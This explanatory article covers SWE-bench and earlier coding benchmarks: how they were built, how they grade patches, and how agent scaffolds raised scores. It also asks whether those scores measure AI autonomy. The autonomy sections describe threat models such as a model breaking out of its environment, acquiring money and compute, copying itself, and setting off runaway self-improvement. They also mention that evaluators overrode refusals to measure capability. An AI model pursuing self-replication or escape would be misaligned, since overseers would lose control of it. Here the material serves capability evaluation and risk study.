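# SWE-bench and agentic coding benchmarks as measures of AI autonomy

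## What coding benchmarks test and what autonomy means

SWE-bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them) that measures how well language models repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from problems that people had reported in popular open-source programs on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A model's score is the percentage of these problems it fixes. AI companies began quoting the score when they launched new models, and people who study the risks of AI began reading it as a sign of how much consequential work an AI system could do without help. The 2023 paper, *SWE-bench*, says that progress on the benchmark would be a step toward models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". How well the score indicates autonomy depends on what the test involves and what "autonomous" means.

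### One bug and its repair

Suppose that an online shop runs on a program of a few hundred files. Its programmers keep those files, with a record of every past change, in a repository on GitHub. One morning an employee opens the page of a new product and gets an error message. She files an issue, a short text for the people who maintain the code, and writes that pages crash for products nobody has rated yet. (GitHub's documentation gives bug reports and planned improvements as the usual matter of issues.)

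A maintainer traces the crash to a function that works out a product's average rating. It adds up the ratings and divides by their number, and for a new product that number is zero. He adds two lines:

```
  def average(ratings):
+     if not ratings:
+         return None
      return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

This is a patch: a description of which lines to add and which to remove, in a form that a standard program can apply to the files. The plus signs mark the additions. To get the patch into the shop's code he opens a pull request, a proposed change that, as GitHub explains in its glossary, the repository's collaborators accept or reject. He also includes a unit test, a few lines of code that run one small part of the program and compare the outcome with the expected one:

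```
def test_product_without_ratings():
    assert average([]) is None
```

This test fails on the old code, because the division by zero stops the program, and passes on the new code. An older test in the repository, which checks that ratings of 4 and 5 average 4.5, passes on both versions, so the repair has not broken the ordinary case.

Testers can grade a language model's patch without reading it, which is useful when they want to grade thousands. They give the model the issue and the old files, then use software called a grading harness to apply the model's patch and run the tests. A repair counts as correct only if it passes those tests. A programmer who made the function return 0 instead of `None` would also have stopped the crash, but would fail. Whether that repair is worse depends on what the shop wants its pages to show, which the employee didn't specify.

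### Short functions: HumanEval

Most coding benchmarks before October 2023 used tests in the same way, but on far smaller problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the most widely used, HumanEval, along with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. In each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the model receives the opening line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and has to write the rest. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then check whether the code is correct. In one problem, the function must add up all the odd numbers in even positions in a list. A correct answer fits on one line, and Codex had a 17 percent chance of producing one in a single attempt.

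Chen and colleagues graded code with tests because many different programs can do the same job. The common practice had been to reward similarity to a reference answer, but when they computed a standard similarity score for Codex's answers, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. They also noted that programmers judge one another's code by tests. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already contained solutions to published programming puzzles. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, so it lacks that protection.

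Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it they drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that pass.

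Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt and 70.2 percent with 100. The larger number overstates what the model can do alone, because someone must pick out the attempt that works using tests that a programmer working alone would not have. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with a version of Codex that had extra training on standalone functions. Given 100 attempts, it produced at least one passing answer for 77.5 percent of the problems. When they submitted only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5 percent.

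Even so, scores on HumanEval rose quickly. GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, had solved none of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gave scores of 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5 and 67.0 percent for GPT-4. *Reflexion* (Shinn and Berman, 2023) reported 91 percent for a system in which a model receives feedback on an attempt, writes notes on what went wrong and uses them when it tries again. It reported 80 percent for GPT-4 without this help, well above OpenAI's figure, so even a test as simple as HumanEval could produce quite different scores for the same model.

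Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so close together near the top that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two criteria: the differences between the top scores are small enough to be statistical noise, and the scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. The paper found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined and names HumanEval as one that saturated quickly. Its definition leaves out human performance, so models have not necessarily matched people on a saturated benchmark.

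Some of the high scores were also inflated because incorrect code had passed the original tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an extended HumanEval with more tests, on which almost every result dropped, by up to 28.9 percent.

HumanEval's other limitation, which more tests could not fix, is that its tasks are small. Everything the model needs is in the prompt. In the shop example, the employee reported a problem on a page, but the fault was in a function elsewhere, and the maintainer had to find it. The codebases in SWE-bench average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding test files, according to Jimenez and colleagues. That was more than the models of 2023 could usually take in at once, and the human repairs touch only about 33 lines on average. A model that writes excellent short functions may still fail to find those lines, or overlook that code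 in another file depends on them. HumanEval gives a model no opportunity to fail in these ways, so a score of 91 percent on it is almost no evidence of how well a model would avoid such failures. Even within single functions, Codex had difficulty when a description strung together a long chain of operations.

### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it needs some means of acting to look through 3,000 files. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a basic agent, which combines a model with an ordinary program called the scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the text so far and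 sends it all back to the model, which chooses the next action. The loop runs until the model returns an answer or the run meets a stopping condition, such as the model repeating itself endlessly.

An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results set no upper limit on a model's risk, because someone could later train the model further or build a better scaffold around it.

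### What autonomy meant in 2023

People concerned with AI risk used "autonomy" to mean the ability to carry out long, consequential work without human help, including AI research. This is far more demanding than the ordinary sense of the word, in which a thermostat is autonomous.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists making and acting on long-term plans among the capabilities that particularly worried the company, along with gathering power and resources. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, which tested them on tasks such as phishing a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. The group found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed dangerous capabilities,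 with separate entries for long-horizon planning, AI development and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of its environment, earns money and uses it to run more AI systems.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR (formerly ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave the most concrete definition of autonomy. An AI system can replicate and adapt autonomously to the extent that it can make money, spend it on computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy is failing and change it. They worried that once a system can do all this, people would have to estimate what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over years. The four agents they tested managed only the easiest of 12 preparatory tasks.

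All of this concerns what a system can do. Shevlane and colleagues want separate tests for whether it would do so unprompted. METR's study measured ability, so when the models refused a task, the overseers replaced the refusal with a statement of willingness and let the run continue.

By the end of 2023 the idea had entered company policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) names "autonomy and replication" as one of two general sources of catastrophic risk, the other being deliberate misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has a risk category called "model autonomy", which takes in both self-replication and AI research. (In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a later revision, AI self-improvement and long-range autonomy appear as separate entries.)

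Most of these abilities are hard to measure. For 48 runs, Kinniment and colleagues needed people to prepare the environments, watch the agents, play the phishing victim and judge the outcome. A unit test doesn't require these people. Coding is also part of the abilities being tested, since installing a model on a rented server is a programming task, as is much of the daily work of AI research. Code repair therefore became one of the tests of autonomy, though different kinds of test could give very different results. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model fixes 19 percent of SWE-bench issues but completes none of the self-replication tasks in 100 trials.

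### From a test score to automated research

To treat a SWE-bench score as evidence about autonomy in this sense, one has to move through three claims:

1. The agent passes the tests on issues from real repositories.
2. The agent can do software work alone.
3. The agent can automate AI research.

SWE-bench measures only how well a model does specified coding tasks, so any conclusion about its broader autonomy is an inference. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework sets out levels of autonomy that run from such tasks to independent AI research. A model reaches "medium" if it can acquire resources through a chain of actions or, with basic scaffolding, carry out well-specified coding tasks in a standalone or toy repository. "High" requires open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that would be a significant step toward self-improvement. At "critical," the model can do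 AI research without human involvement, for example by finding and confirming a way to double compute efficiency. OpenAI feared that a model at this level could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. It did not claim that reaching one level implies reaching the next, and it noted that even a model at "high" would not yet have shown that it could sustain improvements.

It is reasonable to expect some connection between performance on coding benchmarks and autonomy. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research-engineering tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. The longer a task took people, the less often the agents succeeded, and the relation was close. They used this relation to derive an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the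 agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. At that rate, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself runs. If length accounts for most of a task's difficulty, then bug repairs and research projects lie on one scale, and progress on short tasks is some evidence about performance on long ones.

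Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. In transcripts of failed runs, the agents seemed to struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. Performance improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, which somewhat weakens the objection to measuring agents on tidy ones. SWE-bench issues are tidy by this standard because someone has already noticed and described the problem, and a maintainer has judged it worth fixing. An agent doing software work alone would have to decide what needed doing and judge when it had finished, without a hidden set of tests to check its work.

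Inferring autonomy in AI research from coding benchmarks is a further stretch. A researcher trying to get twice as much out of the same computing power has no issue report that identifies the waste. She has to choose which idea to try, use scarce computing time to test it and decide whether the gain is real. However, AI systems can affect the pace of research before they can do all of this. OpenAI's framework counts the ability to do open-ended engineering tasks as an immediate speed-up for AI research, even while people still choose the experiments.

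## How the Princeton team built SWE-bench in 2023

Seven people wrote the paper that introduced SWE-bench. Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, who contributed equally, were at Princeton University, as were Alexander Wettig, Shunyu Yao, Ofir Press and Karthik Narasimhan. Kexin Pei was at the University of Chicago. In an interview, Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang recalled that he and Jimenez sketched the idea on a whiteboard in one day in June 2023. He said they could not afford to have people write tests, as OpenAI had done for HumanEval, so they looked for existing ones.

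Maintainers of open-source projects often add a test when they fix a bug, as in the shop example, and GitHub keeps the issue, the fix and the test together. The team had to find the cases where all three were present and the code still ran.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues took the 100 Python packages downloaded most in August 2023 and checked that their licences allowed free use. The team preferred popular packages because it expected them to be better maintained and to have clearer rules for contributors and more tests. The benchmark draws on 12 of these packages, whose repositories supplied 93,139 pull requests (the paper rounds this to about 90,000).

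A script then kept only the pull requests that met three conditions. The maintainers had merged the request into the code. The request resolved an issue, which the script recognised from phrases such as "fixes #24" in the title, the description or the notes on individual changes. It also changed a file with a word like "test" in its path, a sign that the contributor had supplied a test for the repair. This left 11,407 candidates, 12 percent of the total.

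The script turned each candidate's changes to test files into the hidden tests and everything else into the gold patch, the human-written repair that resolved the issue. The titles and descriptions of the linked issues became the problem statement. To avoid giving away the solution, the team left out comments posted after the repair's first commit.

In the last filtering step, the team ran the code for each candidate. For each release of each project, they read the installation guides and set up by hand an environment with the right versions of Python and the other packages it needed. Software then installed the code as it stood before the repair, added the new tests and ran them, applied the gold patch and ran them again. The team dropped any candidate that failed to install or run, which generally removed half of them. They also dropped every candidate without at least one fail-to-pass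 test, which fails before the gold patch and passes after it. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they later show whether a model's repair has broken something else.

If a maintainer's fix adds a function called `mean_or_none` and the test calls it, nobody working from the issue alone could guess its name. The team therefore also discarded tasks whose first run produced the errors typical of a missing name. This check catches only the most obvious unfair tests. It misses tests that require the exact wording of a warning, for instance, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* shows one such test from the finished set.

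In the end 2,294 tasks remained, about one in 40 of the original pull requests.

| Repository | What the software does | Pull requests | Candidates | Final tasks | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | websites | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 37.1% |
| SymPy | algebra | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 16.8% |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 | 10.0% |
| Sphinx | documentation | 4,931 | 645 | 187 | 8.2% |
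| Matplotlib | charts | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 8.0% |
| pytest | software testing | 5,147 | 750 | 119 | 5.2% |
| xarray | labelled data tables | 3,416 | 812 | 110 | 4.8% |
| Astropy | astronomy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 | 4.1% |
| Pylint | code checking | 3,848 | 787 | 57 | 2.5% |
| Requests | web requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 | 1.9% |
| seaborn | statistical charts | 1,004 | 203 | 22 | 1.0% |
| Flask | small websites | 2,434 | 107 | 11 | 0.5% |

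More than a third of the benchmark comes from Django, and Django and SymPy together make up over half. A SWE-bench score therefore depends heavily on how well a model handles one web framework. Nobody chose these proportions, and they probably depend partly on which projects' old releases were easy to install and test, since 30 percent of Django's candidates passed the last filter but only 9 percent of Astropy's did.

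### How large a task is

The average issue is 195 words long, and the average gold patch adds or removes 32.8 lines across 3 functions and 1.7 files. A few very large patches raise the patch averages (the largest changes 5,888 lines). The median patch changes about 15 lines in a single function, so the typical repair is closer to the two-line shop example than the averages suggest, but the model still has to find the right function among hundreds of thousands of lines.

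The projects also differ widely in the size of their repairs and codebases. Django's repairs are the smallest, averaging 18.5 lines, while xarray's average 124.8. Requests has 30,000 lines of code, and Astropy has 804,000. Most of the tasks are bug fixes. Among the labels that maintainers attached to the issues, 442 indicate a bug and 167 a feature request.

### Grading one task

One of the Astropy tasks concerns QDP, a text format for data tables that people often write by hand. A user reported that Astropy crashed on a file beginning with `read serr 1 2`, a command that marks the columns as having error values. Astropy recognised the command only in capitals, although the QDP program ignores case. The user included a two-line file that caused the crash and asked that it load normally.

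A model that attempts this task gets the issue and the old code, but neither the gold patch nor the tests, and has to return a patch. In one of the team's experiments, Claude 2, then Anthropic's leading model, also received the file that the maintainers had edited. It changed the pattern that Astropy uses to recognise commands:

```
- _command_re = r"READ [TS]ERR(\s+[0-9]+)+"
+ _command_re = r"read [ts]err(\s+[0-9]+)+"
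```

The grading harness then went through these steps:

1. It reset the repository to its state before the repair and installed it.
2. It added the maintainers' tests.
3. It applied the model's patch. (If a patch does not apply, the harness tries to correct its formatting and applies it again. If that fails too, the task scores zero.)
4. It ran the test files and recorded which tests passed.
5. It compared this record with the task's lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

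This task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests. Claude 2's patch failed the fail-to-pass test and some of the others because it made Astropy accept lowercase commands but reject uppercase ones. The maintainers left the pattern alone and made the program ignore case when matching it. They also changed a second line so that `no` would mark a missing value as `NO` did, although the user had written only about commands. A patch without that second change would have loaded the user's file but still scored zero if the hidden test contained a lowercase `no`.

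A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the record counts as failed. The resolve rate is the percentage of tasks resolved.

There is a good case for refusing partial credit. A patch that passes the new test but fails an old one has broken something else, and a patch that passes half of the new tests has fixed only part of the problem. A maintainer would not want to merge either. But the score then depends entirely on the tests, so one faulty test, out of an average of about 121 per task, can make a correct patch score zero. Sixty percent of tasks also have only one fail-to-pass test, which a wrong patch may happen to pass.

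In 2023 the strict rule did little to lower the models' scores. Jimenez and colleagues found that, of the 1,078 Claude 2 patches that applied in their more favourable setting, 110 resolved their task and another 61 passed at least one fail-to-pass test without resolving it. The other 907 passed none of those tests, and 436 of them also broke something that had worked before.

### The first experiments

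Most repositories were too large to fit in the models' input, so the team tried two ways of choosing which files to show. The first used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The team used the issue as the query and included as many of the top-ranked files as would fit. The second, which the team called "oracle" retrieval, supplied exactly the files that the gold patch had edited. This made the task easier than real bug fixing, because a programmer starting on a bug does not know which files will need editing.

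Either way, the model had to write its patch in a single reply and could not run the code, open another file or try again.

| Model | BM25 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.80% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70% | 4.00% |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 0.70% | 3.00% |
| GPT-4 (quarter of the tasks) | 0.00% | 1.74% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.20% | 0.52% |

The team made the two SWE-Llama models by training CodeLlama, an openly available model, on 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other repositories. Claude 2's score of 1.96 percent, or about 45 tasks, became the usual starting point for comparisons. The abstract of the conference version by Jimenez and colleagues gives it as the best result, and the SWE-bench website lists it as the initial baseline.

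To save money, the team ran GPT-4 on a random 25 percent of the tasks, or 574, and it solved ten of them (1.74 percent). With so few successes, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 1 to 3 percent. On the same 574 tasks, SWE-Llama 13b scored 4.54 percent and Claude 2 scored 4.01 percent, the reverse of their order on the full set. GPT-4 trailed Claude 2 on these tasks partly for reasons that had little to do with repairing software. The version the team used could take in the oracle files for only 84 percent of tasks, and most of its patches were too badly formatted to be tested. Of the 76 patches that the team could sort by test result, ten resolved their task, a slightly higher share than Claude 2's.

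The models' difficulty with long inputs was clearer. As the BM25 limit rose from 13,000 to 27,000 and then 50,000 tokens (the fragments of words in which models read text), the share of tasks whose input contained every file that needed editing rose from 26 to 40 to 46 percent. But Claude 2's score fell from 1.96 to 1.87 to 1.22 percent. Claude 2 also did worse in the oracle setting when the total input was longer. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the models could not find the faulty code among so much irrelevant text.

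They checked this by hiding everything in the oracle files except the lines the gold patch changed and 15 lines on either side. Claude 2's score rose to 5.9 percent, and GPT-4 reached 3.4 percent, this time on the full set. Finding the fault was therefore part of the problem, but hardly the largest part, since Claude 2 still failed 94 percent of the time when shown the right lines. Some of those failures may have occurred because the models couldn't see the hidden code, which a programmer would have wanted to consult.

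The models' patches were usually too small. Claude 2's were about 20 lines long, compared with 44 for the gold patches for the same tasks, and rarely changed more than one file. The team found that many near misses failed because they fixed the immediate problem without accounting for other code that relied on the same function. Models did worse when asked for whole rewritten files instead of patches, and Claude 2's oracle score fell to 2.2 percent.

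Success also varied by project. Claude 2 solved about 16 percent of the Requests tasks and none of the seaborn tasks. Nearly half of the tasks it solved came from Django.

### What the team claimed about contamination

Because the tasks come from GitHub, a model could have seen the repaired code during training and reproduced it from memory. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this by comparing tasks from before 2023 with tasks from 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen. In the oracle setting, Claude 2 resolved 4.87 percent of the older tasks and 4.23 percent of the newer ones. ChatGPT-3.5 did slightly better on the newer tasks, and the SWE-Llama models showed little difference. Only GPT-4 dropped noticeably, from 1.63 percent to zero. The team called the result "largely promising" and thought it unlikely that models were cheating by writing out a later version of the code.

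The comparison was too small to support much confidence. Claude 2 solved around ten of the 244 tasks from 2023, so only a large effect would have been visible. GPT-4 solved none of the 61 tasks from 2023 in its sample, but this is also weak evidence that memory helped, because its success rate on earlier tasks would have produced only about one success. At most, the figures suggest that memory did not help the models of 2023 very much. They could not show how later models would behave, and OpenAI describes the benchmark's best-known subset as "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

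The Princeton team proposed to keep adding tasks. They wrote that anyone could collect pull requests newer than a given model's training data with almost no human intervention. This looks optimistic, because by their own account someone had to set up the environment for each release by hand. Yang told Snorkel AI that finding the 2,294 tasks had not been hard, but that making the results reproducible took the next three or four months. Jimenez had suggested Docker, a tool that packages a program together with the system it runs on. Yang thought Docker was too heavy and chose conda, a lighter package manager, which he later called "a nightmare for reproducibility". Jimenez and colleagues moved the grading harness to Docker in June 2024.

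### Admitted limits and early reception

The paper acknowledges several limits. Every task is in Python. About 2 percent of the issues include images (32 percent for Matplotlib), which the tested models could not see. The team used the simplest methods available and encouraged others to try agents and models with tools. They thought models might do better if they could run existing tests on a repair and then decide whether to keep editing.

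Jimenez and colleagues also warned that generated code can pass tests and still be unreliable, because it is often less thorough, efficient or readable than code people write. In one example from the Python library Requests, a certain kind of text in a request's method name caused a crash. SWE-Llama 13b wrapped the name in Python's ordinary text-conversion function and passed all the tests. The maintainers used their own conversion function, which also handles cases the issue did not mention. The researchers called the model "lucky" and doubted that a human reviewer would have welcomed the patch, but the benchmark gave it the same credit as it would have given the maintainers' fix.

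In an appendix on AI safety, the Princeton team asked what should happen when a coding agent misunderstands what people want and carries out the task anyway. They hoped researchers could use SWE-bench to study such failures under controlled conditions. The grading rule is of little use for this because it records only whether the tests pass.

ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper in January 2024 as an oral presentation, and Jimenez and colleagues presented it in Vienna that May. According to Latent Space's *[State of Code Evals] After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks*, a podcast episode with Yang, the benchmark was ignored in October 2023 and became an industry standard only after Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin. Yang remembers that some of the people who did comment early on thought the tasks looked impossible for a language model.

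## How agents replaced single-shot answers in 2024

On 12 March 2024 a start-up called Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent that resolved 13.86 percent of SWE-bench issues, compared with 1.96 percent for Claude 2. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) describes an agent with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. Unlike the models in the Princeton experiments, Devin could test a patch and revise it.

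According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin attempted a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 tasks, and resolved 79. Given sampling error alone, its rate on the full benchmark could be about 11 to 17 percent. Devin had up to 45 minutes per task and no human help. Cognition deleted all later changes from each repository's history because they included the maintainers' fix, and checked the successful runs by hand to confirm that Devin had not found the fix online.

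Even 11 percent would have been more than twice the 4.80 percent that Claude 2 managed when told which files to edit. How much of the gain came from working in a loop is less clear. Cognition revealed little about Devin's design or the models inside it, and The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming* pointed out that the comparison lacked newer models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. One of Cognition's examples shows the loop at work. A scikit-learn issue suggested a line of code that used a variable before defining it. Devin copied the line, ran the tests, saw the errors and corrected it, whereas a model with a single reply would have submitted the mistake.

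However, feedback was not enough for Devin to solve most tasks. In a separate experiment, Cognition gave it the hidden tests along with the issue, and it passed only 23 of 100.

### A cheaper subset and a public ranking

Agents cost more to run than single replies because the model processes the growing record of its earlier steps again at every step. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists an average cost of $2.51 per task for SWE-agent, the Princeton group's own agent, running on GPT-4. At that price, all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks would cost about $5,800.

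In March 2024 the Princeton team released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks on which the same run would cost about $750. The SWE-bench website recommends it to anyone short of computing power. The team excluded tasks if the issue had images, outside links or fewer than 40 words, if the repair changed more than one file or more than three places in that file, or if the tests checked error messages. They then sampled 300 of the remaining tasks.

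The filters used to select Lite's tasks favour easy ones, although the website describes Lite as preserving the difficulty range of the original. Developers working for OpenAI estimated that about 22 percent of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10 percent of Lite tasks. Scores on Lite are therefore higher. In August 2024, the top score was 43 percent on Lite and 20 percent on the full benchmark.

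The team also kept a public leaderboard, where developers could submit results through a pull request. Martinez and Franch (2026) note in *What's in a Benchmark?* that earlier research on automatic program repair mostly lacked such a place to compare results. They counted 212 entries by September 2025, 79 on Lite and 133 on Verified, the subset that OpenAI and the Princeton team released in August 2024. Companies had submitted 106 of the entries and academic groups 67. A small start-up could appear in the same ranking as Amazon or IBM, and Lite had made the cost affordable. Lite then fell out of use, and its most recent entry in that count dates from June 2025.

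The leaderboard ranked whole systems, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a high position reflected a better model, a better scaffold or several attempts at each task. Xia and colleagues found that most of the closed-source systems came with published patches but no record of the steps that produced them.

### SWE-agent's interface

SWE-agent, an open-source agent, came out within weeks of Devin. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) reports that the agent resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47 percent, with GPT-4 Turbo, which is within the margin of error of Devin's score. The same model had resolved 1.31 percent when it received files from a search and had to answer in one reply, so the scaffold accounts for the difference.

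Yang and colleagues observed that programmers use editors designed for people, while agents had only a plain command line. A command line can produce too much irrelevant output for a model, has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and gives no warning when a change breaks the code. So they built a set of commands for the model and called it an agent-computer interface.

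SWE-agent's search commands look for file names or text and list at most 50 matches. If there are more, SWE-agent prompts the model to narrow the search. The file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time and how many lines lie above and below, and the model can scroll or jump to a line. To edit, the model gives a first line, a last line and the replacement text, and the viewer then shows the changed passage. Before accepting the edit, SWE-agent runs a linter, a program that detects errors such as a missing bracket. If the linter finds a serious error, SWE-agent discards the edit, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. To save space, SWE-agent shortens all but the last five results to one line each.

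The team then removed or changed one feature at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on Lite again:

| Version | Resolved on Lite |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% |
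| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| Plain command line only | 11.0% |

The smallest of these differences is five tasks out of 300 and could be due to chance. The larger ones show that models can need quite specific tools. Editors for people normally step through search results one at a time, but the model did worse with that kind of search than with no search commands at all. GPT-4 Turbo tended to look at every match until it reached the $4 limit per task or ran out of room in its input. Showing whole files also hurt performance, which is consistent with Claude 2's earlier trouble with long inputs.

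On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67 percent with retrieval and a single reply, 11 percent with a plain command line, and 18 percent with SWE-agent, which added an interface designed for the model. More than half of the improvement therefore came from letting the model run commands at all.

Editing remained a weak point. In just over half of the runs on the full benchmark, the linter rejected at least one edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2 percent after one rejection. Successful runs were short, with a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. Yang and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would help much. In about half of the failures on Lite, the agent had produced a fix that was wrong or too narrow, which a better editor could not prevent.

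### Agentless and the need for autonomy

In July 2024 Xia and colleagues asked whether the model needed to choose its own steps at all. Their system, Agentless, puts every issue through the same sequence:

1. Locate the fault. The model sees a list of the repository's files and names the suspicious ones, and a text search suggests others. It then sees an outline of those files, picks out functions and classes, reads their code and marks the places to edit.
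2. Write repairs. The model produces 40 candidate patches for those places.
3. Validate them. The model writes tests intended to reproduce the bug, and Agentless selects one that does so on the old code. It runs the project's existing tests and then the new one, discards the patches that do worse and submits the most common of the rest.

Agentless prompts the model at each stage but does not let it choose the next step. With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks, or 32 percent, at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent with the same model resolved 18.3 percent at $2.53 per task. Agentless had the best result of any open-source system at the time, although eight closed systems ranked above it.

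Much of Agentless's success came from generating many patches and choosing well among them. When it ran no tests and submitted the most common patch, it still resolved 77 tasks, more than SWE-agent did with GPT-4o. Running the existing tests raised the total to 81, and adding generated tests meant to reproduce each bug raised it to 96. For 126 tasks, at least one of the 40 patches was correct, so perfect selection would have resolved 42 percent. The generated tests were often unreliable. Agentless found a test that reproduced the bug for 213 tasks, but only 94 of these tests passed when run on the maintainers' own fix.

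*Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) observes that Agentless does software maintenance without any autonomy. Bug repairs are similar enough that people can write down the steps in advance, and a system that follows those steps gets the same credit as one that plans its own work. In 2024 a system could score 32 percent on SWE-bench without being able to plan, so a score alone doesn't show autonomy.

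The task may still sometimes reward autonomy, for two reasons. First, about half of the Lite issues already name the file that needs editing. On issues with no clue to the location, where a fixed search is less useful, the closed-source agents did better than Agentless. Second, Xia and colleagues based their case partly on the weaknesses of the models of the time, which could take 30 or 40 turns on an issue and fail to recover from an early mistake. A model that recovered better would lose less by choosing its own steps.

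### From 2.7 to 28.3 percent with GPT-4

*CodeR* (Chen, Lin et al., June 2024), by a team from Huawei and several universities, divides the work of fixing a bug among five GPT-4 agents. A manager agent chooses one of several plans that the researchers wrote beforehand. In the standard plan, a second agent reproduces the bug, a third looks for the faulty code, a fourth edits it and a fifth tests the result. Each agent picks its own commands but cannot change the order of the stages.

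CodeR resolved 85 of the 300 Lite tasks, or 28.3 percent. In a trial on 50 tasks, it resolved 11, but only 5 without the separate agents and plans, and 7 without the special tools for finding faults. These numbers are small, but a comparison with other scaffolds also suggests that scaffold design affects results. Using the same November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, the retrieval system scored 2.7 percent, SWE-agent scored 18.0 percent, and CodeR scored 28.3 percent, more than ten times the retrieval system's score.

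OpenAI cited this range of scores as a reason to repeat its risk tests even after a model has been trained. Kinniment and colleagues had given a similar warning about better scaffolds. But the CodeR and Agentless scores also depend on planning that people did. Chen, Lin and colleagues considered their expert-written plans a key factor in CodeR's success, so its score of 28.3 percent reflects both GPT-4 and human planning, which matters when using it to judge autonomy.

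The grading software also affects scores, but far less. When Chen, Lin and colleagues graded SWE-agent's published patches in their own environment, its score fell from 18.0 to 16.7 percent.

### Simpler scaffolds and stronger models

In July 2025 the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, an agent written in about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more code to connect it to a model and start a run. It scored 65 percent on Verified using only an ordinary command line, without SWE-agent's special commands. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 11 percent on Lite a year earlier with essentially the same setup. The two subsets differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for the choice of tasks to explain. Newer models evidently needed much less help with searching and editing. The project page later listed a score of 74 percent with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

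The team also used mini-SWE-agent to return to its original purpose of comparing models. According to the SWE-bench website, the main leaderboard mixes many kinds of system, so the team added a "Bash Only" ranking (Bash is a common command line) in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. This has since become the default view of Verified. Differences between entries there reflect the models more than differences on the open leaderboard do, though some models may still suit this scaffold better than others.

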